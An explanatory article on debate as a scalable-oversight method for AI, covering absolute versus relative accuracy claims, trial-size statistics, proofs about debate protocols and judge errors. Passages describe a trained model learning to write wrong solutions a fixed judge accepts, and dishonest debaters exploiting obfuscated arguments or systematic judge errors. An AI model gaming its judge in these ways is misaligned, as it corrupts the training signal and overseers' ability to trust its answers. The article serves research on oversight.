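# Absolute and relative accuracy claims for AI debate, and whether results on simple tasks hold for advanced systems

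## Debate as an oversight method, and two kinds of claim about its accuracy

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems debate a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do reads the exchange and decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It is a form of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer gives accurate feedback to a more capable AI system.

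How useful debate is depends largely on how often the judge reaches the right verdict. Claims about this accuracy can be absolute or relative. An absolute claim states how often judges are right, for example at least 95% of the time in debates on a certain kind of question. A relative claim compares procedures, for example by stating that judges are right more often with debate than with some other method. Most debate experiments compare procedures, so they are better evidence for relative claims than for absolute ones.

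### The oversight problem

Developers train today's language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those scores, and the language model is then trained to earn high ones. Annotators who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful rather than be truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not follow the science has no good way to tell whether the report is correct, or whether a new draft is better than the old one.

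Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For harder tasks, the person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because the explanation may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken and need criticism in turn. In a debate, this process continues until it reaches something the human judge can settle.

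### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater learns in training to raise its own chance of winning.

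The judge also needs a rule for deciding, and Irving and colleagues suggest one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

One worked example of debate asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. Because the judge can change sides, as happens twice here, the game ends when a debater sees no further statement that would help, rather than when the judge feels sure. Alice also may not switch to a new answer. If she had answered Bali with "Hawaii", she would have lost, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

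The full case for Alaska or Bali is a branching tree of points, replies and replies to replies, far too large to read, and a debate follows only one path through it. That path can stand in for the rest only if strong debaters chose it, since each would have steered towards any other line of argument that served it better. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a master's opening move is good but can watch two masters play on from it and count the score at the end.

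All of this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, we can hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

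"Debate" covers several procedures, and an accuracy figure applies to the particular procedure, debaters, judge and questions that produced it. In many experiments, the researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the debaters always disagree. In the proposer-critic format of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one system offers a solution and the other may agree with it. Some experiments have the debaters write each round simultaneously, while others let one debater read the other's argument before replying. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge states a probability for each answer after each round, then either ends the debate or continues it. The judge's final score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule rewards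 honest probabilities and discourages needless rounds.

### Consultancy and direct question answering

Experimenters measure what the argument between two debaters adds by comparing debate with setups that lack it. The simplest is direct question answering, in which the judge picks an answer without help. This measures what the judge could already do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, stress that it is a baseline and not an oversight method, since no stronger model takes part. Any oversight method worth using should beat this baseline.

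Some experiments create an information asymmetry by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read a text. In direct question answering, the accuracy of a judge without the text sets a floor, and that of a judge who has read the whole text sets something like a ceiling. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call these the naive judge and the expert judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Researchers hope that debate will raise a judge's accuracy most of the way from the floor to the ceiling. This is a form of sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts with AI help can match experts, who supply the right answers.

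Consultancy is an intermediate method between direct question answering and debate. One AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions, but no opponent argues back. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline in 2023. They assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and doubled its length limits so that a consultancy round could contain as much argument as a debate round. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single, possibly misleading expert addresses a person who cannot check its claims.

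Forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time is artificial. In open consultancy, the consultant instead chooses which answer to defend. The version used considerably affects how hard the baseline is for debate to beat, and researchers disagree about which is fair. Kenton and colleagues pair open consultancy with open debate, where one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it.

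Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy in a way that other experiments largely follow. In debate, it is the share of questions the judge answers correctly when two copies of the same model argue the two sides. In consultancy, it is the average of the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer and when it defends the incorrect one, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%.

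### Helping a judge and rewarding a model

Someone with a hard question can run a debate, read it and treat the verdict as the answer. Irving and colleagues mainly intended debate for training, where the verdicts of many debates act as rewards and the debaters learn to win. After training, the developer can stop after the second step of the game, in which the system gives its answer, and skip the debate itself. The important measure is then how often the trained system answers correctly, which depends only partly on the judge's accuracy.

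In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use one model for both sides of a debate. As Alice, it writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it then writes a critique. A weaker model, which is not updated during training, judges the exchange eight times. Alice's reward r is the share of votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers say they care more about the accuracy of Alice's solutions, and about whether she learns to exploit the judge, than about raising the judge's accuracy for its own sake.

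The two uses can also differ in which mistakes matter. Suppose a judge examines 100 proposed answers, half of them wrong, and makes ten errors. The judge is 90% accurate whichever errors it makes, but accepting ten wrong answers means training rewards the model for them, while rejecting ten right answers only withholds rewards the model should have received. Elasky and colleagues, who study debate as a way of labelling answers for reward, make this point and report a measure that weighs performance on right and wrong answers equally, instead of plain accuracy.

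Most experiments before 2025 measured judges' accuracy without training any models. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues described this accuracy as a proxy for how useful a protocol would be as a training signal. They noted that the theory of debate promises accurate supervision only once training has brought the debaters to convergence. Michael wrote the same year that the experiments had shown that a supervisor can become more accurate, but that the goal is to train more accurate models.

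### The distinction of 2019

Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell distinguished absolute from relative results in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article in the online journal Distill. Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters and studying the judge. OpenAI's announcement of the article, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), also explains this proposal. Such an experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. A trial with unskilled liars could not establish this, since honesty might win only because the liars had not practised.

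Irving and Askell saw a difficulty in choosing the questions. Debate is for questions whose answers nobody has by other means, since developers would otherwise train on those answers directly. But an experimenter who doesn't have the answers cannot tell whether the judge was right. They proposed starting with simple questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, and working up from there. Every early measurement of accuracy therefore concerns questions unlike the ones that matter most.

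Under the heading "Relative accuracy may be enough", Irving and Askell wrote that such measurements would ideally yield results of the form "debate structure A is truth-seeking with 90% confidence". They doubted that a result like this would carry over to advanced AI, since it might hold in an experiment with simple tasks and break down later. They proposed to settle, if necessary, for results of the form "debate structure A is reliably better than debate structure B", which they thought might carry over more easily. If such a result did carry over, developers would at least know to use A.

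The 90% in the passage is a degree of confidence. The article puts no number on "truth-seeking", so a reader cannot tell whether a judge who errs once in twenty debates would qualify. A and B are both forms of debate, whereas later experiments mostly compare debate with consultancy or with an unaided judge. Knowing that A is the better choice also does not show that A is good enough to rely on.

Another idea in the same article makes that last gap look more serious. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a bias once somebody exposes it would reach answers far beyond their unaided ability, while a judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed would reach worse ones. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They call this only an intuition, but if it is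 roughly right, one debate structure can be reliably better than another even when both leave the judge below the threshold.

### The two claims defined

Stating the claims exactly requires a fixed judge, fixed debaters, and a fixed distribution of questions, each with one correct answer. Let acc(P) be the probability that the judge's verdict under protocol P is correct on a question drawn at random from that distribution.

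An absolute claim about P then has the form

acc(P) ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

Here ε is the highest error rate the claim allows, and δ is the highest allowed chance that a protocol with a larger error rate passes the test by luck. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the claim is that the judge errs on at most one question in a hundred, and a protocol that errs more often would pass the test at most one time in twenty.

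A relative claim about protocols A and B has the form

acc(A) − acc(B) > 0,

with both accuracies taken over the same questions. It too needs a degree of confidence, since it rests on a sample.

Both definitions require a correct answer, but debate is meant for a wider range of questions. *AI safety via debate* discusses learning "complex human goals and preferences", and the formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) covers questions from how to solve a system of equations to which of two immigration policies to choose. Experimenters have no answer key for questions like the second, so they can't directly test either claim on them.

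*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses absolute claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. This one requires that a system trained by debate make mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases at the end of training, and that its error rate not exceed ε once it is in use. A ranking of protocols could not replace either bound. The bounds have the same form as the absolute claims defined above, but they apply to the trained system's mistakes rather than the judge's.

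Neither kind of claim implies the other. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the judge is right 60% of the time under protocol A and 50% of the time under protocol B, which is no better than chance. The relative claim for A is true, but the judge is still wrong 40% of the time under A. Now suppose the judge is right 97% of the time under A and 99% under B. A satisfies an absolute claim with ε = 0.05, but the relative claim for A is false because B is more accurate. A relative claim implies an absolute one only when combined with another absolute claim. For example, if the judge is right at least 90% of the time under B, and A is more accurate than B, then the judge is right more than 90% of the time under A.

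Experiments can show that debate works better than an alternative even when judges still make many mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that judges who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 84% of the time after debates between human experts and 74% of the time after consultancy. Debate had a clear advantage, but judges still erred about one time in six. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading arguments by the model Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.25% to 48.75%. The gain is encouraging for debate, but judgments that are wrong 42% of the time would make a poor training signal.

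### How many trials each claim needs

For an absolute claim, the most favourable outcome is a run of n debates in which the judge makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of such a run is (1 − ε)^n. The 95% upper bound on ε is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher error rate would make the run even less likely. Solving (1 − ε)^n = 0.05 gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a judge errs on at most 1% of questions therefore takes about 300 debates without a mistake, and showing an error rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000.

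Greater confidence requires fairly few extra debates. The 3 in the formula is the approximate value of −ln δ at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the value is about 4.6, so the 1% bound needs about 460 clean debates. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small clinical trials in which no patient suffers harm, recommends this more general kind of formula because it lets researchers choose the confidence level.

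A single error in n debates raises the 95% upper bound on the judge's error rate to about 4.7/n, so the 1% claim then requires about 475 debates. Even a judge with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of judging 300 debates without a mistake. An experimenter who hopes to certify such a judge should plan for many more than 300.

Debate experiments report accuracies too low to expect a run without errors, so the aim is to estimate the error rate. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) show in *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample sizes for surgeons, that estimating a proportion to within five percentage points takes about 400 observations in the worst case, when the true proportion is 50%. With 100 observations, the margin is about ten points either way.

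A relative claim calls for a different calculation, with two risks to control. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and 80% is a common choice. For protocols with true accuracies p₁ and p₂ and mean p̄, Hickey and colleagues give the number of trials per protocol as

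n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, the bracketed term is about 1.71 and its square is about 2.93. Dividing by 0.01, the square of the gap in accuracy, gives about 290 trials for each protocol. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared.

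| True accuracies of the two protocols | Trials needed for each protocol |
| --- | --- |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,100 |
| 80% and 78% | about 6,500 |
| 99.5% and 99% | about 4,700 |

Relative claims take little evidence to establish only when the gap is wide. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, notes that a two-point gap on a test of a few thousand questions is often within the noise. In its re-analysis of one public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

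The percentages published for the experiment by Carro and colleagues are consistent with groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. If those sizes are right, the 95% interval around the 57.6% accuracy under debate runs from roughly 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than chance. The final accuracies under debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight, so the comparison between the protocols is also inconclusive. The significant result is that the debate judges improved on their own earlier choices (p = .028).

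Using the same questions for both protocols can save much of this effort. Some questions are harder than others whatever the protocol, and comparing verdicts question by question cancels much of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a paired difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·r), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between them. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves. The comparison of 80% with 70% would then take around 150 questions, each debated under both protocols. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed for an absolute claim, because there is no second score to pair with.

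Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a judge who finds the passage confusing may get them all wrong. On one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, 300 questions with that much overlap carry roughly as much information as 33 independent ones, and judging all of them correctly would support an upper bound on the error rate closer to 9% than 1%. Michael and colleagues guarded against a related problem, information leaking from one debate to the next, by letting each participant judge only one question per story. Such care is far from universal, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard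 errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Both calculations also assume that future questions resemble the sample. Miller states this assumption explicitly, treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The formulas apply only to that population. Three thousand correct verdicts on questions about short stories bound the error rate for more questions about short stories, argued by the same debaters before the same judge. Another three thousand would tighten the bound but would not extend it to chemistry or to stronger debaters.

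Training weakens the assumption even when the subject stays the same. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues did comparison runs in which a model trained against the judge with no opponent. The judge did not change and the mathematics problems came from the same source throughout, but the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. An error rate measured at the start of such a run would have been out of date before the end. Irving and Askell had called the step from their proposed experiments to future AI systems "a hard ask", because nobody has those systems to experiment on.

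## What has been proved about debate, and under which assumptions

A mathematical proof about debate holds in every case that meets its assumptions, so it can support an absolute claim without a sample of questions or access to future AI systems. The first theorem about debate, from 2018, assumes perfect debaters and a perfect judge, and under those assumptions no verdict is wrong (ε and δ are both zero). Later theorems assume less about the debaters, but they cover fewer problems or tolerate some errors. Most still assume that the judge is right.

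### Perfect debaters before a weak judge

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time: its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists count such algorithms as fast. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue that the answer to a yes-or-no question q is yes and no, respectively, and H reads their statements and decides.

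Which problems H can settle depends on the length of the debate. Without a debate, H can solve only problems in P, the class that fast algorithms can solve. If Alice may offer one piece of evidence x, H can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when she has some x that H accepts whatever y Bob gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there exists" for Alice or "for all" for Bob. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question q, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

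A small example shows how this works. Alice opens with A1 or A2, Bob replies with B1 or B2, and Alice closes with C1 or C2. The judge would give these verdicts on the eight possible debates:

| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | Verdict if Alice closes with C1 | Verdict if Alice closes with C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | B1 | no | no |
| A1 | B2 | yes | yes |
| A2 | B1 | yes | no |
| A2 | B2 | no | yes |

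Working backwards from the end shows who wins. If Alice opens with A1, Bob replies with B1, and the judge says no whatever she adds. If she opens with A2, she can answer B1 with C1 and B2 with C2, and the judge says yes both times. A perfect Alice therefore opens with A2 and wins, so the answer is yes. If both debaters spoke at random, the judge would say yes half the time, because four of the eight possible debates end in yes.

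Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer within polynomially many statements. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there exists" and "for all" conditions ending in a fast check, which the judge can run. If Alice chooses the values after each "there exists" and Bob chooses those after each "for all", Alice can force the check to return yes exactly when the chain is true. The judge reads only one transcript, even though a debate with 100 two-way choices has about 10³⁰ possible transcripts.

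Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly says that four are below 8, she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two, and Bob points to that half. Alice then correctly claims one prime from 8 to 11, which leaves her claiming two from 12 to 15, where there is only one, and Bob points there. After two more splits she is defending the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that one number. Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 splits.

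The theorem requires debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a bad move. It also assumes we can choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a developer has to work with the people available. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical training to reach perfect play. They hope that nearly perfect debaters would be honest too, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument". Random processes cause another difficulty, because a debater simulating one can pick each random outcome to suit its own case. Every step then looks plausible, but the end result is very unlikely.

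### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, so he has to count the primes himself. A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, in debates between people about mostly simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents had no short and simple way to rebut, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Such arguments arose spontaneously in the experiments, and in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator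 Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that debaters may drift towards them in some settings.

Barnes also gave a mathematical example. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can quickly show that it is not by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of her ten claims are true. Bob must pick the false one, and Alice then divides the range he picked into ten again. If he guesses, his chance of picking correctly is one in ten each round, or one in 100,000 for five rounds in a row.

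The judge can't conclude anything from Bob's failure, because Bob would have failed in the same way if x had been prime. The 2018 theorem still holds, since a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor x. But the example contradicts the hope that real debaters will find it easier to refute a lie than to tell one.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out the entire argument in steps small enough to check. The other debater can then go through the steps one at a time and find the faulty one without much computation. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

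The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. Each question the judge asks the oracle counts as human effort, since in practice a person must answer it. The debaters can ask it any number of questions, on the assumption that they have learned to predict what people would say.

A protocol has completeness c if, whenever the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against any Bob. It has soundness s if, whenever the correct answer is no, an honest Bob keeps any Alice's probability of winning at or below s. Useful protocols have c above one half and s below one half.

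Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, if human judgement has no randomness, debate can decide any problem that a computation can solve in T steps with questions of length l to the oracle. The protocol achieves c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. Alice writes down the whole computation, Bob names one step he disputes, and the judge checks that step. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T and the judge's in proportion to l log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

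People disagree with each other and with themselves, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle as random. In their example, a researcher wants to use published studies to find out whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find the flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

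Small errors can add up in such a computation. If each of 1,000 steps is off by 0.0005, the final probability may be off by as much as 0.5. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that shifting the oracle's probabilities by at most some amount shifts the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. Under this assumption, debate decides the problem with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, using a number of human judgements proportional to K².

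Stated as an absolute claim, a single debate has an error rate of up to 40% on every question the theorem covers. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates reduces this to 1%. Under the theorem, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is still large. With K = 1, Alice's stated probability has to be accurate to within 1/600, and checking it with the published protocol takes roughly 20 million judgements, more than any developer could pay for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

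The same protocols work when Alice must come up with the solution herself. She writes a plan and a justification for it, and the debate covers both. In every version, though, Alice must write a complete argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end, even though the protocol spares them from reading it all.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out can take a lot of work. A programmer would have to document every part of a large program before anyone had raised a doubt about it. Prover-estimator debate returns to the gradual narrowing of the 2018 protocol, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, which is easier than finding the flaw.

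1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random with Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim under discussion into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
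4. Bob's new probabilities may imply a different probability for the larger claim than the one he gave before. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she got it wrong. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

The example of the large number x shows how Bob can counter obfuscation. He is sure that one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor but has no idea which, so he gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors. Alice doesn't know which range it is either. Suppose she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can settle the matter at once. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It is also zero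 if she says that 90% is too high, because Bob has stated his uncertainty accurately.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Their procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so it can't be used for training. Bob needs more computation than Alice by a factor that doesn't depend on how clever she is but includes the term 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this term is about a billion, so q has to be small.

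The method also has a weakness when Alice is telling the truth. Suppose x is prime and all ten of her claims are correct. A dishonest Bob can insist that x is not prime and again give each claim a 90% chance of being true. His conclusion is wrong, but each of his estimates is off by only 0.1, so Alice can point to only a small error in each one.

The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Alice's argument about x has ρ = 10, which is as unstable as a ten-part argument can be. It fails if any of its parts fails, so if each part is wrong 1% of the time and no two are wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time.

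Arguments that pool a lot of evidence do better. If two thirds of 600 studies find that a drug works, about 100 of the 400 favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority was in doubt. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4, and ρ would be the same for 6,000 studies. Mathematical proofs tend to be more like the argument about x, because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep debate for questions of evidence.

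Let d be the number of times the debate narrows. The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument, and the argument is ρ-stable, each on a share of at least 1 − γ of questions. Then she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, on at least 1 − 2γ of questions.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of the size described above limits her average reward to her accuracy divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small amount η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

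An unstable argument can therefore make Alice lose even when her answer is right, but it does not let her win with a wrong answer. Alice needs only one stable argument for each question, and training should reward her for finding it.

A second theorem extends this result to bound the trained system's error rate. It applies to equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives his best response. Suppose two conditions each hold on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions: Alice can answer all her subclaims, and her arguments are ρ-stable. Then at every such equilibrium she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The theorem also covers approximate equilibria, where neither player could gain ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. This is an absolute claim in the sense defined earlier, and the safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on this protocol. The bound applies to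 Alice's answers over the whole distribution of questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

The conditions allow far less error than the conclusion does. For an error rate below 1%, ε must be 0.002. If ρ = 4 and d = 5, then ρ^(d+1) is 4,096, and each condition may fail on at most one question in about two million. Training must also bring both debaters within about 0.0000005 of their best possible rewards. The margins are this small because the reward for an honest answer is only 1/4,096, so a slight flaw elsewhere could outweigh it.

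An earlier version of the paper used the wrong kind of probability in its definition of stability, so the main theorem did not follow from it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The revised version appeared in July 2026.

### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict.

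Their main method resembles doubly-efficient debate. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, which take three more. In total, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

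Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same trick to the judge's own reasoning and prove that debate can settle a problem with a number of queries proportional to log n exactly when the problem belongs to PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE in which the computer also receives some fixed advice for each input length n. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries. A judge who reads bits at random and accepts being wrong a third of the time can lower this minimum by at most about three queries.

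The paper estimates that the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, whatever the problem. That is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit needed to judge the full debate, and is 63 queries for a circuit with 10¹⁸ gates. Both numbers are tiny compared with the length of the debate, but reading so few bits makes each one matter more. If a judge had a 1% chance of misreading each of 23 bits, there would be a 21% chance of at least one error. The theorem also returns to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, and whether limited debaters could achieve the same result is an open problem.

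| Result | Guarantee | Debaters | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original debate game (2018) | Right verdict on every PSPACE question | Unlimited computing power, perfect play | Fast algorithm that makes no errors |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Honest side wins at least 3/5 of debates on each question, or all of them if judgement is not random | Honest side needs polynomial time and a fully written argument | Human judgement defines the truth |
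| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly | Near equilibrium, with stable arguments that Alice understands | Human judgement defines the truth |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | Right verdict after reading about log n bits | Unlimited computing power, perfect play | Reads every bit correctly |

### Judges who make mistakes

As the last column shows, none of these theorems allows for a judge who is wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work on debate defines what is correct by human judgement. If people share a misconception, a debate that works perfectly will reproduce it. Bob's criticism depends on the judge in the same way. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

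A single mistake by the judge can make debate give the wrong answer under perfect play. In the table of eight debates, suppose the judge wrongly says no after A2, B1 and C1. Bob can now answer A2 with B1 and win whatever Alice says next. He could already win against A1, so with perfect play he now wins every time, although the judge is right about seven of the eight debates.

Longer debates make this worse. Suppose Alice and Bob take ten turns each, with two possible statements at every turn, and Alice is right. The judge decides correctly unless Bob uses a particular rhetorical trick in all ten of his turns. This happens in one in 1,024 possible debates, so the judge would be about 99.9% accurate on random debates. But Bob can win every debate by using the trick every turn. Randomly scattered mistakes would rarely give him such a reliable way to win, so systematic errors are more dangerous.

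In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, as Carro and colleagues report. They also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, since good average performance would not protect it.

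A jury is more accurate than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, a majority of them errs 2.8% of the time. If all three always fall for the same tricks, the majority errs 10% of the time, as often as one judge.

Carro and colleagues tested the idea with people and with AI models. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No form of jury significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges as a group, and enlarging panels from three members to seven did not reliably help. In panels made up of copies of one model, members who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than members who started with a wrong answer corrected it. This fits the prediction about shared errors, but the diverse panels varied both the models and their assigned personas,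 so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The debaters also argued for fixed statements and could not search for the jury's weaknesses.

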